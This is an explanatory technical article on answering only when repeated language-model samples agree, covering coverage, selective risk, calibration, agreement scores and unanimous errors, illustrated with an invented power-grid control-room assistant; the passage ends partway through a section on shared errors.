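# Answering only when repeated AI samples agree: accuracy, coverage and deferral thresholds for high-stakes decisions

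## What answering only on agreement means

In selective prediction, an automated system answers some cases and passes the others to a person. With a language model, a program that produces text from learned probabilities, a simple way to choose the cases is to ask the same question several times and release an answer only when the answers agree. The released answers usually contain a smaller share of errors than the full set would, but people have to handle the remaining cases.

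In an invented example, a language model assists the operator in a power grid's control room. A transmission line is carrying more current than its rating allows. The model receives the line loadings and breaker positions and proposes one switching action from a fixed list, such as closing a breaker to move some of the current to a parallel line. The software around the model queries it ten times. If enough of the ten proposals are the same, the software shows that action to the operator. Otherwise the operator gets the case without a proposal and works it out as usual.

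### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. An unusual draw early on can change the rest of the answer, including the conclusion. A *sample* is one complete answer produced this way.

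A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ it becomes

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 (invented numbers). At temperature 0.5, these become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so ten samples will agree more often even though the model has no more information. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so the ten samples are nearly identical and their agreement gives almost no information about whether the answer is right. A rule like "eight of ten must agree" is therefore meaningful only if the temperature at which it was tested is also given.

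Users cannot always choose that temperature. AWS's *Request and Response*, documentation for Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon's hosting service, gives a range from 0 to 1 with a default of 1. But OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists the setting as removed from Claude Opus 4.7. It also warns that requests to Claude Sonnet 5 succeed with the setting included, but the setting has no effect. An engineer could therefore record the wrong test temperature without realizing it.

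Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers either. The developer Willison (2025) quotes an analysis from the company Thinking Machines Lab that traces the remaining variation mainly to server load. A busy server processes more requests together, and the size of that batch can change the arithmetic slightly, sometimes enough to tip a close choice between two tokens. Variation that depends on how many other people are using the server is a poor basis for an agreement rule. Engineers can remove it, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent for a serving system with repeatable output. At temperatures above 0, that system also accepts a seed for each request, a number that fixes the random draws. Ten samples can then differ and still be reproducible later, which would help anyone investigating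 a bad switching proposal.

### From a vote to a confidence signal

Repeated sampling first drew attention as a way to get better answers, with no thought of withholding any. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, prompted a model to write out its reasoning before its answer, drew 40 samples, discarded the reasoning and kept the most common final answer. For samples $a_1, \dots, a_m$ the chosen answer is

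$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if sample $i$ gives answer $a$ and 0 if it does not. The bet behind the method, called self-consistency, is that correct lines of reasoning converge on one answer while mistaken ones scatter.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5 percent, with a single answer built from the most probable token at each step, to 74.4 percent. The experiments used 2022 models, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about current ones. In the same experiments, the small model UL2-20B scored 0.0 percent both with and without the vote on a task of joining the last letters of four words. Voting can only select among answers that the model produces with some frequency.

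Wang and colleagues also found that the share of samples backing the winning answer was correlated with accuracy on GSM8K. They suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. This extends voting from choosing an answer to deciding whether to give one, though their paper supports it with only that benchmark. The model's own probabilities were less useful because, after adjusting for length, they were similar for correct and incorrect solutions.

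Agreement on the answer also doesn't show that the reasoning is correct. In one of their examples, two samples correctly conclude that Albany, Georgia, is not the most populous Albany in the United States, but the population figures in the argument are inaccurate. Ten samples from the control-room assistant could likewise name the same breaker for ten different reasons, some of them false.

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, use the strictest form of the signal as a baseline for their own method, counting an answer as high-confidence only if all eight samples match. They call agreement rates "at best indirect proxies for correctness", which seems fair. The vote measures how concentrated the model's answers are, and one has to test for each model and task whether more concentrated answers are more often correct.

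### Threshold, coverage and selective risk

The simplest *agreement score* is the share of samples that give the most common answer:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{m}\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a).$$

If eight of ten samples propose closing the same breaker, the score $s(x)$ is 0.8. The *threshold* $\theta$ is the lowest score at which the system may answer or act. Under the *agreement rule*, the system answers when $s(x) \ge \theta$ and otherwise *defers*, passing the case to a person or another system.

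Two numbers describe the result. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write a selective system as a pair: $f$ produces the answer, and $g$ is 1 when the system gives that answer and 0 when it abstains. *Coverage* is the share of all cases that the system answers,

$$\phi = E[g(x)],$$

and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answered cases,

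$$R = \frac{E[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{\phi}.$$

Here $E$ is the average over all cases, $y$ is the correct answer, and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. On a finite set of cases, coverage is the fraction of cases answered, and selective risk is the fraction of those answers that are wrong. *Selective accuracy* is one minus selective risk.

Neither selective risk nor coverage means much alone, because a system can avoid all errors by deferring every case or reach full coverage by answering every case. The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves from lenient to strict, showing every available tradeoff between the two.

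### The reject option before language models

In the 1950s, engineers were studying machines that could decline to answer. Chow (1957) worked on automatic character recognition, in which a machine identifies characters from a noisy signal. Chow allowed the machine to reject a character and looked for the best system under a given set of weights on errors, rejections and correct recognitions. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection. Both papers assume that the designer fully knows the underlying probabilities, which nobody does for a language model reading a grid snapshot.

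El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, dropped that assumption and asked what a system can learn from examples alone. One of their strategies closely resembles the agreement rule. The system collects every candidate rule that classifies all the training examples correctly, then answers a new case only if all of those candidates give the same answer. This strategy never errs, and they proved that no error-free strategy can have higher coverage.

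The proof assumes that the labels contain no noise and that the true rule is among the candidates. The true rule then fits every training example and stays among the candidates that must agree, so any unanimous answer is correct. Even under these conditions, an error-free system may have to reject every case. This happens for some distributions of cases when the candidates are all the ways of separating cases with a straight line or plane.

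Nothing guarantees that even one of ten samples from a language model is right, so all ten can agree on the same wrong answer, which is called a self-consistent error. The ten-of-ten rule looks safer than it is because it resembles a strategy whose proof relies on at least one member of the group being right.

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied selective classification to deep networks by putting a threshold on a trained network's confidence score, without changing the network itself. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network erred on about 6.5 percent of images when it answered all of them. With a target error rate of 1 percent, it answered 78.6 percent of the test images and erred on 0.92 percent of those.

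They also compared two scores. One was the largest class output from a single run of the network. The other measured how much the outputs varied across repeated runs with parts of the network randomly switched off, which is similar in spirit to sampling a language model. The two performed almost identically on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, at 60 percent coverage and counting only the network's top guess, the single-run score left a 10 percent error rate and the repeated-run score more than 20 percent. A score has to rank likely errors below other cases, and repeating runs does not guarantee that.

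### Abstaining models and stated confidence

An agreement rule is applied outside the model, so a grid operator can tighten it from eight of ten matching samples to nine of ten without changing the model. People often confuse this with a model that abstains by itself or one that outputs a confidence score.

A model that abstains by itself learns when to do so in training. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) trained an image classifier to learn its reject option together with its answers, for a coverage chosen in advance. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) trained small open language models to choose between solving a question and delegating it before attempting an answer. Prompting alone did not produce reliable choices, but training did. Models that learned only to copy the correct solve-or-delegate label lost, on average,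 about two thirds of their original performance in mathematics. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct choices, avoided that loss.

On mathematics questions with one four-billion-parameter model, the reinforcement-trained choice scored 0.80 and agreement among five sampled answers scored 0.78, on a measure that gives equal weight to both decisions (1 is perfect). The agreement score required no training but needed five full answers per question.

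A stated confidence is a number that the model attaches to its answer. Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026), in *GLiDE*, describe a model that outputs a probability for each option on a list. Such a number is an estimate of accuracy that one can check, since about 90 percent of all answers given with 90 percent confidence should be right. An agreement score of 0.9 means only that nine of ten samples matched, and the accuracy of answers at that score might be 99 percent or 60 percent.

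The three can occur in one system. An outside rule can apply its threshold to a stated confidence instead of an agreement score, and a model can have "I don't know" among its possible answers, as GLiDE does for knowledge questions. An agreement rule then has to treat ten samples of "I don't know" as a deferral, even though they agree perfectly.

### A thousand invented cases

Suppose engineers have collected 1,000 past overloads and identified the correct action on the list for each one. The assistant draws ten samples per case and gives the most common proposal as its answer. The numbers in this table are invented.

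| Rule | Answered | Right | Remaining errors | Deferred | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer every case | 1,000 | 850 | 150 | 0 | 100% | 150/1,000 = 15% |
| At least 8 of 10 agree | 700 | 665 | 35 | 300 | 70% | 35/700 = 5% |
| All 10 agree | 500 | 490 | 10 | 500 | 50% | 10/500 = 2% |

The three rows are points on one risk-coverage curve, and subtracting neighbouring rows shows the effect of each stricter threshold. Requiring eight of ten samples to agree, rather than applying no rule, defers 300 cases, in which the assistant's answer was wrong 115 times and right 185 times. Operators therefore lose 1.6 correct proposals for every error the rule stops. Requiring all ten to agree defers another 200 cases, of which 25 were errors and 175 were correct, so operators lose seven correct proposals for each additional error stopped. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile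 depends on how much harm a wrong switching action would do and how much time the operators have.

Selective risk also excludes the outcomes of deferred cases. Under the strictest rule, operators must resolve 500 overloads themselves, and the 2 percent does not include any mistakes they make.

In each of the ten errors left in the bottom row, all ten samples named the same wrong action. A stricter threshold can't catch these errors, because ten of ten is already the limit. What does agreement prove about an answer, and how many unanimous errors should an operator expect?

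Someone also has to judge whether the threshold that gave 2 percent on the test cases will give a similar figure in the control room. The engineers measured the 2 percent on past overloads, with the grid as it stood then, and a public benchmark would be even less like the conditions operators face. The rule will run on nights when a storm has taken out two lines and a substation is down for maintenance.

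## Measuring agreement and the accuracy-coverage trade-off

Before software can count matching samples, someone has to decide when two answers are the same. That decision can change an agreement score more than the choice of formula does.

### When two answers match

If the control-room assistant picks from a fixed list of actions, two samples match when they name the same entry. Most other answers need some cleaning before they can be compared. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) used a separate parser for each kind of question. The arithmetic parser extracted the final number and treated 26 and 26.00 as identical, and the multiple-choice parser kept only the letter. Physical quantities also need a tolerance, since one sample may put a line's loading at 412 megawatts and another at 412.3 (invented numbers), which no operator would call a disagreement.

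Strict text comparison can treat equivalent answers as different. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy was 81.5 percent when an answer counted as right if it contained the answer key's text or the key contained it, but 43.6 percent when the two strings had to be identical. Comparing samples with one another raises the same problem. An overly strict matching rule would defer many cases in which the model had given the same answer ten times in different words.

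In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group free-text answers by meaning. A language model checks whether each answer implies the other, and two answers share a group only if both implications hold. Both checks are needed because an answer can imply a less complete one. For example, "Close breaker 14 and lower the output of plant B" implies "close breaker 14", but an operator who saw only the shorter instruction would leave out half the remedy.

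An agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools such as a search engine, can reach the same final answer by different routes in different runs. Engineers measuring agreement therefore have to decide whether to compare only the final answers or the whole sequence of actions. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), models produced between 1.6 and 3.3 distinct sequences of tool calls, many of which differed only in the order of a few calls. Order rarely matters when an agent looks up two documents, but it matters a great deal when switching power lines. Closing a parallel path before opening the overloaded line keeps customers supplied, while the reverse order may cut them off.

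### Four scores for the same ten samples

Suppose the assistant writes its proposals as free text, and ten samples include "Close breaker 14" four times, "Open breaker 9" three times, "Shut breaker 14" twice and "Lower the output of plant B" once. Grouping them by exact wording gives counts of 4, 3, 2 and 1, but grouping them by meaning merges "close" and "shut" and gives 6, 3 and 1.

Let $p_1$ be the share of samples giving the most common answer, $p_2$ the share giving the next most common, and so on through $J$ distinct answers. The vote share is $p_1$. The gap between the top two answers is $p_1 - p_2$. Entropy measures how widely the answers scatter,

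$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{J} p_j \ln p_j,$$

and is 0 when all samples match. Some researchers turn it into a score between 0 and 1, with higher values for more agreement, by computing $1 - H/\ln J$. *Semantic entropy* is the same $H$ computed over groups of answers with the same meaning. Where a provider reveals token probabilities, they can replace the simple counts.

| Score | By wording (4, 3, 2, 1) | By meaning (6, 3, 1) |
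|---|---:|---:|
| Vote share | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gap between top two | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Entropy (lower means more agreement) | 1.28 | 0.90 (semantic entropy) |
| Normalized entropy score | 0.08 | 0.18 |

When all ten samples match, $J$ is 1 and $\ln J$ is 0, so the normalized score is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Software has to set the score to 1 in that case, or the rule will fail when it should let the answer through.

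Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, compared vote share, gap and normalized entropy on eleven models and nine reasoning datasets, with 40 samples per question at temperature 0.4. To motivate the alternatives to vote share, they describe two distributions in which the top answer has 50 percent of the samples. In one, the second most common answer has 49 percent. In the other, nine answers share the rest equally. Vote share is 0.50 for both, but the gap is 0.01 for the first and about 0.44 for the second.

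They scored each measure by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. For GPT-4, the gap scored 0.114, entropy 0.116 and vote share 0.119, compared with 0.154 for the better of two ways of asking the model how confident it was. For the open model LLaMA-70B, vote share did best at 0.154, followed by the gap at 0.165 and entropy at 0.182. The differences among the three measures are small compared with the improvement over stated confidence. These models are now old.

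The choice of score matters even less under strict rules. If nine of ten samples match, only one differs, so each score has the same value in every such case. If eight match, the remaining two can either match each other or differ. When they differ, the gap is larger (0.7 against 0.6), which suggests more agreement, but the entropy is also larger (0.64 against 0.50), which suggests less. Lyu and colleagues' results don't establish which is the better guide in these cases. Vote share is a sensible default because it is easy to explain to an operator and loses little at high thresholds.

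### What unanimity proves

Suppose that a model gives a certain answer with probability $p$ on each independent sample. Then $k$ samples all give that answer with probability $p^k$. If $p^k$ is below 0.05, unanimity would occur less than one time in twenty, so seeing it is evidence that $p$ is higher. The lowest value of $p$ that survives this test is

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/k},$$

which is a 95 percent lower bound on how often the model gives that answer.

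| Samples, all matching | Lower bound on repeatability |
|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.90 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 299 | 0.99 |

Ten matching samples are therefore compatible with a model that would propose something else a quarter of the time. The figure for five is a little generous, because the answer is chosen from the same samples used to measure agreement. A model split evenly between two actions will be unanimous over five samples 6.25 percent of the time. Mehta's more general bound also covers split votes, but it is looser. Its margin at ten samples is 0.43, so a perfect score would show only that the true share is at least 0.57.

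These figures bound only how repeatable an answer is, and a repeatable answer can be wrong. If the grid diagram in the prompt omits a breaker that a crew installed yesterday, the model may name the same wrong action in all 299 samples. An engineer could then state with 95 percent confidence that the model will keep naming that action at least 99 percent of the time. Measuring how often repeatable answers are right requires cases with known answers, and detecting mistakes that the samples share requires other checks, such as a panel of different models.

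Small samples also make the rule erratic. A case on which the model gives its most common answer 90 percent of the time will pass a ten-of-ten rule only 35 percent of the time ($0.9^{10}$). If the same overload occurs on Monday and again on Thursday, the operator may get a proposal on one day and none on the other. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* measured this noise for agents and found that, with ten runs per case, its consistency measure had a split-half reliability of 0.66. Split-half reliability shows how closely the results from two halves of the runs match, with 1 being a perfect score.

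### Temperature and independence

The bound requires independent samples. *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, a forum post, reports that answers became artificially consistent across sessions when the chat services' memory feature was initially left on. In Mehta's tests, Gemini 3 Pro produced identical action sequences in more than 99 percent of runs at temperature 0.7, until he also set top-p, which limits each draw to the most probable tokens, to 0.95. An agreement rule would have passed nearly everything under the original settings. A quick test is to check the agreement scores on questions the model often gets wrong. If those are unanimous too, the sampling may not be working.

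There is no generally correct temperature. Lyu and colleagues used 0.4, while Arana and colleagues and Mehta used 0.7. In Mehta's small test on 20 questions, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 lowered agreement without reducing accuracy. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average number of distinct action sequences in five runs rose from 1.0 to 1.7, while accuracy stayed at 85 percent. For Gemini 3 Pro, the average rose from 1.0 to 2.2, while accuracy stayed at 75 percent.

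### Drawing and reading the curve

Drawing a risk-coverage curve starts with sorting the labelled cases from the highest agreement score to the lowest. The selective risk after each case is the number of errors so far divided by the number of cases so far. For example, if five sorted cases are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the selective risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. The last value is the plain error rate, since at that point the system answers every case.

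The *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC) is the average of these values,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{(i)},$$

where $R_{(i)}$ is the selective risk on the $i$ highest-scoring of $N$ cases. Here it is 0.20. If both errors had come last, it would be 0.13, and if both had come first, 0.71. AURC therefore depends on both how many errors there are and where they sit in the ranking. Comparing two systems by AURC makes sense only on the same cases.

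AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1. The five cases contain six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in five of those pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

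A system can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) reports both AUROC and an area measure of selective performance, where higher is better, for several models on synthetic mathematics problems. With agreement as the score, Qwen 3 32B had an AUROC of 0.995 and a selective area of 0.38, while GPT-OSS 20B had a lower AUROC, 0.958, and a selective area of 0.83. Qwen's selective area was probably low because it got few of the problems right. If so, operators could use agreement to identify nearly all of its correct answers, but would still have few answers to keep.

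Agreement scores also produce many ties, and no threshold can separate tied cases. In the thousand invented overloads, 500 cases were unanimous, so the curve starts at 50 percent coverage and 2 percent risk. Plotting software that extends it down to zero coverage has put the tied cases in an arbitrary order. With the scores grouped into that example's three bands (all ten samples agreeing, eight or nine, fewer than eight), the AUROC is 0.82, but an operator who needs a risk of 0.5 percent can't get it from this score at any coverage.

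Readers should start with the part of the curve that people could use. If the control room can handle 300 deferred cases in a thousand, only coverage of 70 percent or more is feasible, and a summary such as AURC mixes that range with parts of the curve that will never matter. Readers should also check the low-coverage end, where risk should keep falling as the rule gets stricter. If risk levels off or rises there, the highest-scoring answers include errors that no threshold will remove.

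### Ranking errors last

A deferral threshold uses only the order of the confidence scores, so a selective system doesn't need *calibrated* confidence, meaning scores that match how often the answers are right, though people often assume it does. A model that is right on 85 percent of cases and gives every answer a confidence of 0.85 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which cases to defer. Another model might give 0.52 to every right answer and 0.51 to every wrong one. Its scores are poorly calibrated, but a threshold between the two values defers every wrong answer and keeps every right one.

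Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, tested whether this distinction matters in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to state a confidence with each answer, using one of three rewards. The first depended only on correctness. The second also subtracted the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which encourages calibration. The third ranked a batch of answers by confidence, adding points for right answers and subtracting them for wrong ones, with the largest amounts at the top.

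The next table shows results on questions that require combining several facts, the kind the models had trained on. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference between confidence and accuracy. Lower is better for both ECE and AURC.

| Reward in training | ECE | AURC | Accuracy at 10% coverage | Accuracy at 50% coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correctness | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% |
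| Correctness and calibration | 0.05 | 0.51 | 53.5% | 50.4% |
| Ranking | 0.24 | 0.44 | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The best-calibrated model was clearly worse at choosing which answers to release. On cases where all three models were right or all three were wrong, its confidence averaged 0.45 for right answers and 0.39 for wrong ones, compared with 0.89 and 0.52 for the model trained on ranking. After training on mathematics, the difference between the two rewards was much smaller, with an AURC of 0.24 for the ranking reward and 0.26 for the calibration reward.

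A reward built from AURC should be expected to improve AURC, so a simpler check in the same paper is more convincing. Luo and colleagues used a standard recalibration method to rescale the confidences of the model trained only on correctness. This left the order of the cases unchanged, and selective performance did not change.

Their medical test is much weaker evidence. They chose thresholds on 1,272 exam questions to reach 75 percent accuracy and applied them to 1,273 others. The ranking model answered only 3.0 percent of those, about 38 questions, and got 78.9 percent of them right. The calibrated model answered only 1.4 percent, about 18 questions, and got 72.2 percent right. One more right answer would have lifted it above 75 percent.

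All of this concerns stated confidence. The argument applies to agreement too, because an agreement rule uses only the ranking of cases, but the experiment does not show that agreement ranks cases well. Calibration matters again when someone reads the score as a probability. Mehta found an expected calibration error between 0.09 and 0.17 for agreement in his four models.

### How well agreement finds errors

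Arana and colleagues ran the most direct test of the simplest rule, which is to answer only when all samples agree. They drew five samples per prompt from each of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, using 130 prompts (50 arithmetic problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a constraint, such as listing exactly three items). Of the 520 cases, one for each prompt and model, 421 were unanimous, and 40 of those were wrong (9.5 percent). In the other 99 cases, the most common answer was wrong 61 times (61.6 percent). Answering only when all five samples matched cut the error rate by about half at 81 percent coverage, but 40 of the 101 errors remained.

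They also report that coverage and accuracy stayed the same for every entropy threshold up to 0.5. This happened because they drew five samples, which gives entropy only seven possible values. The lowest one above zero, for a four-to-one split, is just over 0.5, so every threshold up to 0.5 requires all five samples to match. The result therefore doesn't show, as they suggest, that the threshold needs no careful tuning. When they raised it to 0.6 and let four-to-one splits through, coverage rose to 94.2 percent and accuracy fell from 90.5 to 84.2 percent. Calculating from these figures, a little under half of the added answers were right, so even one differing sample was a serious warning of error.

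Agreement separated correct from incorrect answers best on the constraint tasks, with an AUROC of 0.963, compared with 0.680 for arithmetic and 0.656 for multiple choice. The 0.963 deserves little weight because the parser for those tasks recorded only whether an output obeyed the constraint. The "answer" that the samples agreed on was therefore already the result of the correctness check, and a control room with such a check could use it directly instead of counting votes.

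Mehta tested agents built on four models, each answering 200 HotpotQA questions ten times, for 8,000 runs in total. The questions require combining facts from different documents, and the agents used tools to search, retrieve a text and give a final answer. When the ten runs on a question followed at most two distinct action sequences, accuracy was between 82 and 87 percent, depending on the model. With four or more sequences, it was between 41 and 65 percent. The AUROC for detecting wrong answers from consistency ranged from 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. These AUROC values are probably a little high because they use the best of several consistency measures for each model, apparently picked on the same questions.

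He then simulated rules that answer only when every run gives the same final answer.

| Model | Accuracy of one run | 3 of 3 agree: accuracy | 3 of 3: coverage | 5 of 5 agree: accuracy | 5 of 5: coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 88.4% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 88.1% | 55.2% | 90.2% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | 88.7% | 44.2% |
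| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 74.3% | 58.4% |

Majority voting over three runs without deferral added at most 2 percentage points of accuracy, so nearly all of the gain came from withholding answers. The 87 to 88 percent accuracy reported in the paper's abstract for the three-run rule excludes Gemini. For Gemini, the rule deferred a third of the questions and improved accuracy by barely a percentage point.

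Yet Gemini also had the highest AUROC, which was based on the number of distinct action sequences rather than on agreement between answers. Gemini's ten runs followed at most two sequences on 122 of the 200 questions, and its accuracy on those questions was 86.5 percent. At a similar coverage, comparing sequences worked far better for this model than comparing answers, although it used ten runs and the answer rule used three. When Gemini was wrong, its runs apparently often reached the same wrong answer through different sequences. Anyone building a rule for an agent should test both definitions of agreement, since no one could have predicted from the model which would work better.

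Difficulty explains much of the link between agreement and accuracy, because hard questions produce both more disagreement between runs and more wrong answers. After adjusting for difficulty, Mehta still found a relationship for three models but none for Claude (a correlation of 0.01). This doesn't weaken a rule meant to pick out hard cases from a mixture, but it would matter in a control room where operators settle routine overloads themselves and pass only the hard ones to the assistant. On the hardest 36 questions, consistent answers were less accurate than inconsistent ones for three of the four models under Mehta's main grading, though not under more lenient grading.

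HotpotQA is also very different from grid operation. Mehta repeated the consistency measurements on 50 software-repair tasks, and the models ranked in the same order of consistency. But he had no task-by-task results for the full set, so he couldn't use it to test whether consistent repairs were more often correct.

### The 640-question forum test

*A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* reports a far stronger relationship between the stability of repeated answers and their accuracy. Its R² of 0.995 means that a straight-line fit to stability accounts for 99.5% of the variation in accuracy. The author, an engineering leader who says he is not an AI researcher, asked four models how many hours of play there were in the 2023 seasons of eight sports leagues. He asked each question five times in a row, then repeated the exercise once, giving 320 answers in 64 groups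 of five. He also asked 320 simpler questions about the leagues' final scores, with web search off, to check whether each model knew the league at all.

The R² of 0.995 covers the 52 groups left after he removed those in which the model had declined the simpler question. With all 64 groups, R² was 0.94. "Accuracy" here means numerical closeness averaged over the five answers, so the result does not measure how often an answer was right or predict anything about a single answer.

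More importantly, accuracy and stability are both calculated from the same five answers. In an invented example, four answers are exactly right and one is 30 percent too low. Average accuracy is then 94 percent, and stability, which he defines as one minus the standard deviation divided by the mean, is about 0.87. If the stray answer is only 15 percent too low, the figures become 97 percent and 0.94. The arithmetic alone puts groups like these almost on a straight line, regardless of the model's knowledge. A group of five identical wrong answers would fall far off the line, and those cases matter most to a grid operator. Some of his groups came close to this. In four of the five groups farthest from the trend, the answers were more consistent than accurate, and some of these models had guessed too high every time.

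He built the procedure on half of the data and checked it on the other half, but both halves used the same leagues and question. He calls the post "hypothesis-generating", and it should be treated that way. Its better-supported finding is that the models' stated confidence had almost no relation to accuracy (R² of 0.02).

### Paying for samples

Ten samples produce about ten times as much output as one. Mehta puts the cost of three agent runs at $0.03 to $0.15 per question, which is trivial compared with the cost of a wrong switching action. Ten long runs can take longer than an operator with an overheating line can wait, but running them in parallel mostly solves that. Lyu and colleagues found that calibration improved sharply over the first three to five samples and usually levelled off after 15 to 20.

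The software can stop sampling once the remaining samples can't change the decision. Under an eight-of-ten rule, it can stop as soon as one answer has eight votes or no answer can still reach eight. Under a ten-of-ten rule, it can stop at the first mismatch. If the model is equally likely to recommend either of two actions, that takes about three samples on average.

Other methods save more by stopping early when the first samples agree. This suits majority voting, where further samples are unlikely to change the winner, but it is risky for an agreement rule. The system is about to release these answers without human review, and three matching samples show only that the model gives the answer at least 37 percent of the time. *Learning When to Sample* (2026) goes further and examines one finished chain of reasoning to decide whether more samples are necessary. If no more are drawn, the system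 releases an answer without any evidence of agreement, and the answer's reliability depends on how well that examination works.

*SELFDOUBT* (2026) looks for hedging phrases in a single reasoning trace instead of sampling repeatedly. Across seven models and three datasets, traces without hedging led to the right answer 96.1 percent of the time (1,330 of 1,384) but made up only 25.4 percent of cases. One Gemini model produced only seven such traces. Checking agreement partway through an agent's run looks less promising. In Mehta's data, agreement on the second action predicted final correctness with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.60, close to chance.

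### When the model reasons longer

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can often set its length. More reasoning usually raises accuracy when the system answers every question, but its effect on selective accuracy is less obvious.

In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) gave two open reasoning models 30 competition mathematics problems and forced them to reason for between 500 and 8,000 tokens. They accepted an answer only if the model's token probabilities for it exceeded a threshold. At a strict threshold, short reasoning produced very few accepted answers, nearly all of them right. Longer reasoning produced more, sometimes with lower accuracy.

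Selective accuracy can fall with longer reasoning because harder problems also rise above the confidence threshold. In an invented example, a short budget yields five answers, all correct, and a long one yields twenty, eighteen of them correct. Selective accuracy drops from 100 to 90 percent, but the system solves thirteen more problems. The two budgets should be compared at the same coverage, since comparing them at the same threshold is misleading. Thirty problems are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and the confidence score was not agreement. The same shift can still occur with any score that rises as the model reasons.

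More reasoning can also reduce accuracy. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on predicting hidden labels for statements from climate reports. Accuracy rose from 41.7 percent without reasoning to 45.0 percent with a reasoning budget of 64 to 192 tokens, then fell to 35.7 percent at 768 tokens.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) provides the most relevant evidence on agreement itself. It fitted a formula combining several signals to predict whether an answer was right. Agreement was the strongest signal in all eight model configurations, but its weight was between 1.31 and 1.97 without reasoning and between 0.83 and 1.15 with it. In two Qwen models that can run either way, switching reasoning off roughly doubled the weight. Fitted weights depend on what else is in the formula, so these numbers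 cannot be converted into a selective risk. They do suggest that ten matching answers from the same model are weaker evidence with reasoning on than with it off, so a threshold tested in one mode needs a new test in the other.

Longer reasoning can also be a step between answering and deferring. In *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026), a model answered at once if its confidence was at least 0.70 and otherwise reasoned further. It got 84.4 percent of 768 questions right, compared with 71.0 percent when it always answered at once and 85.5 percent when it always reasoned for 1,024 tokens. Reasoning selectively took about half as much output as always reasoning. The control-room assistant could likewise reason longer about an overload when its samples disagree, and call the operator only if they disagree again. But each extra attempt is another chance to accept a wrong answer,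 so the engineers would have to measure selective risk for the whole procedure, including retries.

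## Finding the errors on which all samples agree

When two of the control-room assistant's samples name different actions and only one action is right, at least one sample is wrong. When all ten name the same action, they could still all be wrong, and without an answer key their agreement can't show whether they are. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds a formal logic of evaluation on this asymmetry. An engineer looking for errors among unanimous answers therefore needs information beyond the votes.

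### Why drawing more samples doesn't help

Suppose that on 2 percent of overloads the grid data are out of date, and every sample then proposes the same wrong action. On the other overloads, each sample independently makes one particular mistake 10 percent of the time. (Both numbers are invented.) If $c$ is the share of cases with the shared cause and $q$ is the chance of the random mistake, the chance that all $m$ samples agree on a wrong action is

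$$P = c + (1-c)\,q^m.$$

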